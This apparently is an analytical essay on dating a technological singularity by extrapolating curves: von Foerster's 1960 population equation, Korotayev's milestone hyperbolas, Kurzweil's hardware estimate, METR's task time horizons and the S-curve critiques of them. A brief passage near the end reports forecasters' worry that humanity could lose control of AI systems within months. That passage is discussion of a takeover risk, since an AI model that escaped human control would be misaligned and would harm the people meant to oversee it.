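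Treating births and deaths separately would have exposed a limit. Deaths cannot fall below zero, so a population can never grow faster than its birth rate. In 1960 there were roughly 35 births a year for every 1,000 people. If that rate had continued and nobody had died, the population would have grown by 3.5 per cent a year. The equation requires faster growth than that from about 1999, which makes the last 28 years of the curve implausible. Even if every woman of childbearing age, about a quarter of the population, had a baby every year and nobody died, growth would be only 25 per cent a year. The equation requires more than that from the end of 2022, so the last four years of the curve are biologically impossible.

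*End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog post that re-ran the model, attributes the model's error to its lack of any limit on resources. A resource limit would bend the curve, but it probably doesn't explain what happened, since birth rates fell while living standards were rising. More usefully, the post observes that a pole in 2100 also fits reasonably well by eye if the exponent on the time remaining is 1.17 instead of 0.99. The fit is loose, since a curve of that shape through the actual population of 1960 gives only 5.8 billion for 2020. But it shows how a modest change in the exponent can postpone the pole by more than seventy years.

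The failure may matter for technology as well as population. World economic output had also been doubling in shorter and shorter times over the long run, and that shortening stopped around 1960 too. One explanation is that both changes have the same cause. More people had produced more inventions, which had fed more people. Once families no longer grew with the resources available to them, societies put their wealth into machines, which could replace farm workers but could not invent. If this explanation is right, an economic singularity in the early twenty-first century depended on the population trend and was no longer possible once that trend ended. It could become possible again if AI could do the work of researchers, because people could then use money to expand research.

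### The refit that ends in a peak

In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko repeats the 1960 exercise with much better data, running from 10,000 BCE to 2023. His curve reaches infinity in 2030, three years from the original date, but he finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700. For most of the earlier period, population grew exponentially and took about 2,000 years to double. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, partly because population and the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide followed a linear relation from 1700 to 2000. If he is right, von Foerster and colleagues fitted one curve to at least two different processes.

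Yakovenko also modifies the hyperbola so that population stays finite at the pole. He plots 1/N instead of N, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the pole. The real figures follow such a line until the end of the twentieth century and then bend away from zero. He models the bend by replacing the time remaining, 2030 − t, with √((2030 − t)² + 32²). This square root is smallest in 2030, when it equals 32 years, so population peaks that year and then declines.

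The two formulas give similar results before the bend. With the same constant in the numerator, they differ by 3 per cent in 1900 and by 10 per cent in 1960. The 1960 curve differed from the data it was fitted to by 7 per cent on average, so a demographer in 1960 could hardly have told from the totals whether the curve led to infinity or to a peak.

The date of the peak is also uncertain. The UN, whose projections are based on births, deaths and the ages of people now alive, expects population to peak in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion, more than fifty years after Yakovenko's peak. Yakovenko's formula has to put the peak at the old pole because the formula is symmetrical about that point.

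### The day itself

By 13 November 2026, few people believed the world would end that day. Ta Nea's *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026) describes a social-media trend that mixed the equation with superstition about Friday the 13th and publicity for a superhero film called *Doomsday*. Most experts whom journalists consulted treated the paper as a warning. The economist Javier Birchenall told ABC News that it was a provocation about exceptional growth, IBTimes UK reported. MacEachern, who noted that von Foerster had once been a stage magician, describes the paper in Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026) as an ordinary scientific article with an extraordinary title and conclusion.

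TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population, and in 1962 he and his two co-authors published a further article in *Science*, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". They had recommended cutting the birth rate by about half, and it is now slightly below half its 1960 level. Some people on social media concluded that the prediction had helped to prevent the outcome it described, though the fall in the birth rate has many other causes.

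But if the date was never a forecast, its authors' good sense does not support using their method to make one. The demographer Peter McDonald told ABC that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead, and the 1960 curve extended 66 years ahead. According to Vesti.bg, Joel Cohen concluded that von Foerster was right about the past but wrong about the future. The public worry has meanwhile reversed. *A 1960 study predicted the world will end today. Here’s why* (Cuthbertson, 2026) reports that economists now fear falling fertility, which could leave economies stagnant and health systems overstretched.

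### Turning points from the Milky Way to DNA

Other curves use turning points in the history of life and civilisation, which are harder to define than a count of people but bear more directly on a technological singularity. In 2005, Kurzweil published several charts that plotted how long ago each turning point happened against the time until the next one. The gaps shrank steadily from billions of years to decades. One chart used a list by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis that runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the decoding of DNA.

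Kurzweil called the pattern exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, shows that on Modis's list it is hyperbolic. Following a step that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had taken in 2003, he divided one year by each gap, which turns a waiting time into a rate of events per year. He then looked for the pole that gave the best fit. With y for the number of turning points per year, he found

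y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

The fit was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.999 (1 would mean that every point lies on the curve). Panov's own list runs from the origin of life to the information revolution. Its equation is nearly the same, with a numerator of 1.886, and reaches infinity in 2027. Panov, in Moscow, and Modis, in Geneva, used different sources, and neither knew of the other's list.

According to the equation, the typical wait for a turning point is half the time left until 2029. That works out to about one turning point per billion years two billion years ago, one per thousand years around the time of Christ, and one per century around 1829. Korotayev remarks that Kurzweil could have found 2029 in his own chart. Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a separate calculation about computing power.

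Korotayev thinks the 2029 pole probably marks an inflection point, after which global evolution will slow down over the long term, and he does not expect runaway technology that year. The hyperbola is not evidence for this slowdown, because it has no inflection point and is undefined at the pole. He needs other evidence, and an obvious candidate is population growth, which has already slowed.

A more serious problem is that people have to choose the turning points on these lists, and they tend to divide the recent past more finely than the distant past. For example, an explosion of new animal forms that lasted millions of years counts as one event, while the Industrial Revolution and the information revolution count as two, though they are less than two centuries apart.

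Suppose someone compiling a list of milestones knows nothing about acceleration and picks events so that each is half as old as the one before: 10 billion years, 5 billion, 2.5 billion and so on. The wait after an event of age A is A/2, so the rate of events is 2/A. This is almost exactly Korotayev's equation, including the numerator of 2. About 28 such events cover the time from the origin of the Milky Way to within a lifetime of the present.

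The same habit also determines the date of the pole. In a list of this kind, the pole follows the last event by the same interval that separates the last two events. If those events are 40 years apart and the last is from 1990, the pole is in 2030. A scholar in 1500 who chose events in the same way would have found a pole soon after 1500. The date of the pole would then depend on when the compiler lived, and it would move later with each new edition.

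The high R² is only weak evidence against this. The rates range over about eight powers of ten, and R² for such a curve is normally calculated on logarithms, so it would still be about 0.99 even if the points typically missed the curve by a factor of 1.5. The independence of the two lists is better evidence, because it makes it unlikely that one man's eccentric choices produced the result. But it does not rule out a habit that both men shared, and two educated Europeans writing around 2000 could be expected to share this one.

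The acceleration may still be real, since agriculture began late in the history of our species and industry began late in the history of agriculture. To test it fairly, someone would have to define what counts as a turning point before seeing the dates.

The equation also predicts about five more turning points between 2000 and November 2026, with the rate reaching almost one a year by the end of that period. Someone sympathetic to the idea could perhaps list five, starting with smartphones and AI systems that write fluent text. Whether the curve still holds is a matter of opinion, because it depends on whether these events belong on the same list as the origin of life.

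In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) more or less accept the lists and ask whether the pole is real. In their model, new things arise by combining existing ones, so each novelty adds to the possible combinations. If the model advances in separate steps, the number of things grows explosively but is finite after any number of steps. The pole appears only when the steps shrink to zero and time becomes continuous. Real populations and inventions come in whole numbers, and near the pole the continuous equation departs increasingly from the stepwise one. For this reason, they warn against using their fitted values for long-range prediction.

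They also correct Korotayev's comparison of the milestone curve with the population curve. In the population equation the number of people becomes infinite, whereas in the milestone equation the *rate* of events follows the hyperbola and the total number of events rises only as a logarithm, by fewer than five each time the remaining time shrinks tenfold. Their model produces the population curve from interactions between pairs alone, but it requires combinations of every size to produce the milestones. The three poles fall within three years of each other, but this match is weaker evidence for a single law of history if the curves describe different processes.

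### A Tuesday in 2034

Early in 2026 the programmer Cam Pedersen applied the method to AI, in a half-serious essay called *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. He chose five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination for language models
- the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a dollar buys
- the time between releases of leading models
- the share of code that the programming assistant Copilot writes
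- the number of papers on "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in AI systems unexpectedly

When he fitted hyperbolas with one shared pole to all five, the best date for the singularity was always the latest one he had allowed the computer to try. A hyperbola is almost straight when its pole is far away, so data that follow a straight line fit better the further off the pole is.

Pedersen fitted each series separately and kept only those that had a best date, which left just the count of papers. It gave a Tuesday in 2034, which he stated to the millisecond and displayed with a countdown clock. Leaving out any of the other four measures did not change the date. The Copilot series had only two data points, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through any two points. When a reader found mistakes in three of the examination scores, Pedersen corrected them, ran the fit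 again and got the same date, to the millisecond.

The joke is aimed at people who want a number. The essay uses real data, a standard fitting procedure, a confidence interval and a test of how far each series affects the result, but the date does not mean what the title promises. It depends largely on the rule that a series without a pole does not count towards the date. Under that rule, someone who tries enough series will eventually find one that curves upwards, perhaps only for a few years, and can publish its pole as the date of the singularity.

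Pedersen also draws a more serious conclusion, that the machines are improving steadily while human excitement about them is accelerating. His data support the claim about excitement better than the claim about the machines. An examination score and a share of code cannot exceed 100 per cent, so neither could have grown to infinity however fast AI was improving. He also took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, which would turn exponential growth into a straight line. His four straight lines are therefore compatible with rapid acceleration in what AI can do.

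### What a fitted pole can limit

A hyperbola fitted to a count of people, papers or inventions must fail before its pole, so the pole is an upper limit on how long the trend can last, if the fit is right. How much earlier the trend must end depends on how fast the quantity can grow. On a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, the growth rate is one divided by the time remaining until the pole. If growth cannot exceed 25 per cent a year, the curve must fail at least four years before the pole. If the quantity could double every month, as copies of a computer program might but a human population cannot, the curve could last until about six weeks before the pole.

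The limit applies to the trend and is not direct evidence about a technological singularity. Machines smarter than people might appear while the trend continues, or long after it flattens out.

Some writers draw more from a pole than this. Bellina and colleagues, though cautious, allow that it can be a "harbinger" of profound change, and Pedersen calls his pole a marker for a phase transition, at which a system either becomes something new or levels off. Denis Andreyuk, an economist at Moscow State University, goes further, suggesting in 5-tv.ru's *«Судный день. Пятница, 13 ноября 2026-го»* (2026) that 2027 could bring a rupture like the collapse of the Bronze Age or the fall of Rome. The reasoning behind the milder claims is sound but limited. If growth has sped up for centuries and cannot keep doing so, whatever ends it is likely to be important.

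A reader of the 1960 paper who expected some great change before 2026 would have been right, since the fall in birth rates was one of the largest changes in the history of human life. But the population growth rate peaked 63 years before the equation's pole in 2026, and the yearly increase in the number of people peaked around 1990, more than 35 years before the pole. The equation did not predict either date, or that the change would be a slowdown.

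## Dates from a steady doubling rate and a threshold

An exponential curve has no pole, so a date also requires a threshold. If a quantity is now at x₀, doubles every D years and has to reach a threshold T, then

date = now + D × log₂(T / x₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. Growing eightfold takes three doublings, and a thousandfold about ten. Past data give x₀ and D but not T, which is a judgement about how much of the quantity the event requires.

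If the threshold T is set eight times too low, the predicted date is three doubling times too early, however far away it is. The effect of an error in the doubling time D grows with the number of doublings left. With 30 left, a 10 per cent error in D also moves the date by three doubling times.

### Kurzweil's route to 2045

In 2005 Kurzweil used computing power as the quantity and human thought as the yardstick. AI Impacts pieced his calculation together from several pages of *The Singularity Is Near*. With his estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain, it runs as follows:

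1. Ten billion brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy hardware that performs 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
3. By then the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computation, or a billion times $1,000.
4. Each year's new hardware will therefore perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all living people.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and each year's new hardware will have a billion times the power of all living people.

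Kurzweil dates the singularity to step 5 instead of step 4, which raises the threshold a billionfold and adds 30 doublings. These fit between 2031 and 2045 only if they take less than six months each on average. At two years per doubling, they would take 60 years, and the singularity would come in about 2091.

Kurzweil assumed that growth in computing would speed up, not hold steady, as bigger budgets paid for more innovation. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2020. On his figures, the power that $1,000 buys then rises about tenfold by the early 2030s and a billionfold in the next fourteen years, and the 2045 date depends on that billionfold rise.

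The table shows how far the date moves if someone raises or lowers the threshold.

| Doubling time | Threefold change in threshold | Thousandfold change in threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 months (Kurzweil, 2031 to 2045) | 9 months | 4.7 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 3.2 years | 20 years |

Nobody knows the brain's computing power to within a factor of three, but a threefold change in the estimate hardly affects the predicted date. A thousandfold change is also plausible. Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second was for a machine that reproduces what a brain does, and he allowed up to 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's mind in detail. Using the higher figure for every brain would move his date to about 2050.

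AI Impacts found no reason for the billionfold multiple. The multiple might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. But if the singularity is a profound disruption, it is unclear why it would come with the machines of the mid-2040s rather than those of the early 2030s, which would already equal humanity.

AI Impacts also noticed that Kurzweil counted the hardware made each year, although he wanted to compare humanity with all the hardware in use. This error is minor because, if output at least doubles every year, all the hardware ever made adds up to at most twice the latest year's production, so the correction is at most one doubling. His treatment of software is a more serious problem. Kurzweil accepted that hardware was not enough, and argued that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and that working models of the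 brain would follow. But he never used this to estimate when the software would be ready, so his date is based on hardware alone.

Hardware is behind Kurzweil's schedule. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale for about $2,000 in 2025, performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second at ordinary precision. That is 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, about 200 times less than he expected for around 2020. Even at its lowest precision, the card falls short by a factor of about ten. Kurzweil still kept his dates, including 2029 for human-level AI, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He also has a public bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse indistinguishably from a person. In 2005, many AI researchers considered 2029 absurdly early. Some forecasters now expect comparable systems sooner, though few of them base their forecasts on how much computing $1,000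 will buy.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

The most widely cited version of the method today uses the length of tasks instead of computing power. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes.

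To measure it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the successful times. Where it has no such times, it relies on estimates. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon.

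The hours describe how hard a task is, and AI systems usually finish much faster than people do. Success at the horizon depends on the task, rather than being an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

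A threshold measured in hours, such as a working year, is easier to picture than a billion times all human thought. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times, depending on the year in which the fit begins. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. The table starts from 16 hours and shows how many years it would take to reach some longer horizons at each doubling time.

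| Fit begins in | Doubling time (days) | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) | Three years (6,000 hours) | 40-year career (80,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 2023 | 131 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 2024 | 89 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings. Counted from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, seven doublings end in late 2027, autumn 2028 or early 2030, depending on the starting year chosen for the trend. That choice alone moves the date by two years. At 131 days per doubling, raising the threshold from one working year to a whole career would move it as far.

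The fit from 2019 uses the most data, but its earliest models could do only tasks that take a person seconds. The fit from 2024 describes current methods better but uses fewer models. The fits do not settle whether something lasting changed around 2024, such as the arrival of models that learn to reason at length before answering, so a forecaster has to make that causal judgment to choose between them.

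The first months of 2026 favoured the faster rates. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in the January table. At the three doubling times, the horizon would then reach 16 hours in April, June or October 2026, and Mythos Preview reached it in April. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, reports that the old rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that forecasts based on it looked much too low within weeks. One model with a very uncertain score is weak evidence for an 89-day doubling time, but it does count against a 196-day one. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on a later METR results file, shows doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, close to the January values.

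### How wrong the starting point could be

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had penalised steep curves and so made every fitted curve too shallow. A shallower curve extends further towards long tasks, so the strongest models' horizons came out too long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction shortened recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. In the formula, a 20 per cent reduction is about a third of a doubling, which shifts the predicted date by one to two months.

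Other choices matter more. METR's main example is Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours:

- If METR counts only the tasks it has kept private, the horizon falls to just over 7 hours.
- If METR pretends that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon falls to 9 hours. A better record gives a shorter horizon because a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve.
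- If METR allows for errors in its estimates of how long tasks take people, the horizon might fall by about 30 per cent, though METR cannot rule out anything from no change to 60 per cent.

METR's published interval is wider still, running from 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, a difference of 11 months to two years in the predicted date.

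If every task length is wrong by the same proportion, the predicted date shifts but the doubling time doesn't change. A proportional error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time too, and METR has reason to suspect one. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest estimates in any noisy set tend to be too long, which would make horizons near the top of the range too long as well. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) acknowledges that a consistent error in the long tasks could have led it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

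METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. A fit can estimate a model's horizon well only when the set includes some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated, and METR's chart now carries a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In June METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust. None of the roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so a one-year horizon is almost 70 times longer than anything in the set.

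The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether doublings are equal steps. He re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this easy range in 2023 and 2024, which probably made progress look faster in those years. The easy range can't explain the speed since then. By the figures Lee quotes, the longest horizon rose from 40 minutes in December 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every 100 days over a range where Fithian found each doubling harder.

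### Half right, and on which tasks

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50 per cent success is a low standard when the main weakness of these systems is unreliability. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which for Opus 4.6 is a little over an hour, about a tenth of the 50 per cent figure. If both horizons keep growing at the same rate, requiring 80 per cent success delays every date by between ten months and two years.

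METR agrees that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. On the fitted curve, the 98 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about a minute, but this number depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR estimates that measuring 99 per cent reliability would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty tasks among them. Marcus is right that the 50 per cent chart can't establish reliability. Requiring higher reliability postpones the dates by an amount that depends on the job.

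The kind of task matters at least as much. When a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, a gap of five to seven doublings. On a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success, although price should roughly track the hours of work. Anyone who sets a threshold of "one working year" therefore also has to choose whose work it refers to.

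METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

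This matters for the threshold because training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and METR's original tasks were all of that kind. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI's progress on real work is already diverging from the charts. He reports that the horizon at 80 per cent success on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Four months at one company is a short record, and the company's mix of tasks may have changed. But if the gap persists, a date calculated from METR's doubling time applies to benchmark tasks, and AI will reach the same horizon in ordinary research later.

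### A requirement cut from three years to one

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses time horizons to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can take over software development almost entirely. Forecasters must choose the time horizon such a system would need. Kokotajlo first set it at three years, then lowered it to one year in 2026.

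Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings. At the January doubling times, this moves the forecast for the automated coder five, seven or ten months earlier, although no AI system has improved. Both thresholds are defensible. Teams usually break programming projects into pieces much shorter than a year, so a one-year horizon may be more than enough. But some decisions about the design of a large program cause problems that appear only after several years. METR's data aren't enough to choose between the two thresholds, and METR doubts that the question is well defined. All its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people. An AI system with a three-year horizon might be able to work for three years with a manager's usual feedback, or with none, and METR has no tasks that would distinguish these cases.

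The group's dates have moved much further than the change in the requirement can explain. The Japanese technology editor 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the group's December 2025 model gave May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. That model lets the doublings speed up, and METR notes that changing just the setting for how quickly they do so can move the date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

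By November 2026, all of the group's forecasters thought that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to do every part of AI research, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed things down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi quotes one of them, Eli Lifland, whose median had been about 2030. Thezvi himself puts the chance of a 2027 arrival somewhat below 50 per cent.

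The forecasters' main reason was a METR study of Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, which mainly assisted human researchers. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, D would fall by almost half, and so would the time needed for the seven doublings to a one-year horizon. Yudkowsky had warned in 1996 of this kind of change, in which the doubling time depends on who does the research. But the index measures something different from time horizons, so the factor of 1.9 may not apply to them.

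### From an automated coder to a singularity

An automated coder would not be a technological singularity, even if it arrived on the predicted day. The December 2025 model puts superintelligence more than three years after the automated coder. Besides programming, AI researchers have to choose which experiments are worth running. This skill, often called research taste, resembles the judgement that the AI models lacked in METR's November tests.

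METR also warns against converting horizons directly into research speed-ups. Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI does, because the remaining failures may be more complex and take people longer to repair. Measuring the speed-up would require recording how long researchers spend giving instructions, waiting, checking results and writing code themselves. The study of Anthropic comes closer to measuring it, but its productivity figures rely on employees' own reports. Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while the models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

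AI Futures' next milestone is an AI system that could do all white-collar work better than the top experts, and its forecasters give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of such a system existing before 2028. Even then, factories, laboratories and power stations would take time to build. People could lose control of events before any of this construction was finished, or keep it long afterwards, depending partly on how much they had let AI systems do. Lifland worries that humanity could lose control within 3 to 12 months, but no number of working hours on METR's chart corresponds to that loss of control.

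## How well past data support a long extrapolation

Every date in the previous section depends on the doublings continuing until the quantity reaches its threshold. Critics of singularity forecasts often reply that real growth follows S-curves, so the doublings will stop before then. Data from the early part of a curve can rarely settle this dispute.

### When a ceiling becomes visible

Logistic growth towards a ceiling K follows x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − c))), where c is the midpoint, the date at which x reaches half of K. Long before c, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to an exponential, E = Ke^(r(t − c)). Putting E back into the first formula gives x = E / (1 + E/K), which rearranges to

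x / E = 1 − x / K

When the logistic curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it therefore lies below the exponential by that same percentage. At 5 per cent of the ceiling, it is 5 per cent below the exponential. The quantity can then grow only 20-fold more, or a little over four doublings. A forecaster who extends the exponential for ten doublings from that point predicts a value about 50 times the ceiling.

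How soon anyone can tell an exponential from an S-curve depends on the noise in the data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) thinks most readers would accept that the curves have diverged when the exponential is 15 per cent above the S-curve, which happens when the S-curve reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling. In one of his own examples, the two were still hard to tell apart even when the S-curve was further along. An exponential fits cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, although production had reached about 20 per cent of the S-curve's ceiling by 1951.

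Measurements of AI time horizons are much noisier than counts of barrels of oil. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from less than half the central estimate to more than five times it. A logistic curve falls to half the exponential it first followed only when it reaches half its ceiling, with just one doubling left. Forecasters can detect a bend sooner from a series of measurements than from a single one, but they may still get very little warning.

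### Modis's case for nearby ceilings

Modis argued that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve. Kurzweil had accepted this but expected the ceilings to be too high to matter until after the singularity, so Modis tried to show that they are close. He reasoned that people would see the bend if a process had passed 13 per cent of its ceiling. A process below about 10 per cent would be too young to affect society seriously, like a seedling that may not survive. He concluded that a trend that is already transforming society but still looks exponential must be near 10 per cent of its ceiling, with roughly tenfold growth to come. His examples of oil, transistors and population allowed at most a 14-fold rise, whereas Kurzweil's date requires a billionfold rise in computing power.

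The lower limit of 10 per cent is the weak premise. By 1990 personal computers were already changing offices and homes, and Intel's leading processor had 1.2 million transistors. A 14-fold rise would have ended at about 17 million, but Poulson, the Intel processor that Modis used as his latest data point in 2012, had 3.1 billion. Modis expected at most another eightfold rise, to about 25 billion, by the late 2020s. Apple's M1 Max, which went on sale in 2021, has 57 billion on a single chip, although that figure includes graphics circuits.

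Modis's other predicted ceilings have a mixed record. In an earlier book he fitted an S-curve to American deaths from AIDS up to 1988, when many people feared unlimited growth. The curve levelled off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths. The real figures followed it closely until 1995, then fell as treatment improved. But he also thought internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of Americans and would not rise much above 67 per cent in the European Union. It has since reached about 90 per cent or more in both.

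World population shows most clearly why such ceilings are unreliable. Modis fitted two S-curves to it. The one for 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion people. The one for the whole period since the time of Christ, with one data point every 50 years, reaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. He put the error on the second ceiling at up to 75 per cent either way, with 90 per cent confidence. Even the bottom of that range, about 440 billion, is more than 40 times the first ceiling. Like the margin that von Foerster and colleagues gave for doomsday, his margin of error is valid only if the chosen curve is right.

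Modis also drew a different conclusion than Korotayev from his list of cosmic milestones. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the amount of change each milestone brought. The exponential curve predicts new milestones in 2009 and 2015, one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within another year. The logistic curve predicts the next two in 2033 and 2078, with the pace of change falling since the 1990s. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, though Modis called this a weak argument. The exponential forecast has clearly failed. The logistic forecast may have failed too, if the spread of AI since 2022 counts as a milestone on the scale of the internet, which is a matter of judgement.

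### Ceilings fitted to AI

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve rises fastest at its midpoint, 6 June 2025, so it implies that growth had already begun to slow. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the logistic curve, because they fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, which minimises percentage errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and say that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

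New data soon counted against their ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the paper, has a horizon of 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR had enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, which changes the scores somewhat, but probably not by enough to bring these horizons below the ceiling. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian re-analysed METR's data up to May 2026 and did not dispute that horizons were growing exponentially.

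The second model in the same paper treats the time horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the basic language model and one from the reasoning training that developers began to add in 2024. Each ability follows its own S-curve, with a fitted midpoint of November 2024 for the basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves can keep growing steeply until the last of them levels off. An exponential trend may therefore be a chain of S-curves that continues as long as people keep finding new ones.

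Kurzweil described technological progress as a chain of technologies, each taking over as an older one levels off. Modis replied that such a chain is itself part of a larger S-curve. Neither could show from the curves that he was right, because that depends on whether researchers will make another breakthrough in time.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, added S-curves together instead of multiplying them. They fitted three overlapping logistic curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm about AI, mainly to the cumulative number of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The third wave, deep learning, grows fastest in mid-2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They conclude that the singularity will not come in the foreseeable future.

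The fit is extremely close, with an R² of 0.9996, but the model has ten adjustable numbers. Jin and colleagues also compared it with other formulas using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. Their three-wave model scored 168.55, the log-periodic power law 168.88, a single logistic curve 371 and an exponential 444. The log-periodic power law comes from the study of financial bubbles and describes growth that accelerates towards a critical date. The gap of 0.33 between it and the three-wave model is far too small to choose between the two. The three-wave model has much smaller percentage errors, 3 per cent on average against 15, but these give as much weight to the 1950s, when there were only a few systems, as to recent years.

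Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from academia, industry and collaborations between the two. Adding up these results gives a check on the ceiling. The table uses their published parameters, rounded to the nearest ten systems.

| Systems | Fastest growth in latest wave | Fitted number in 2023 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 2017 | 260 | 350 |
| Industry | 2022 | 330 | 620 |
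| Collaborations | 2021 | 180 | 290 |
| The three added together | – | 770 | 1,260 |
| All systems, fitted directly | 2024 | 770 | 1,740 |

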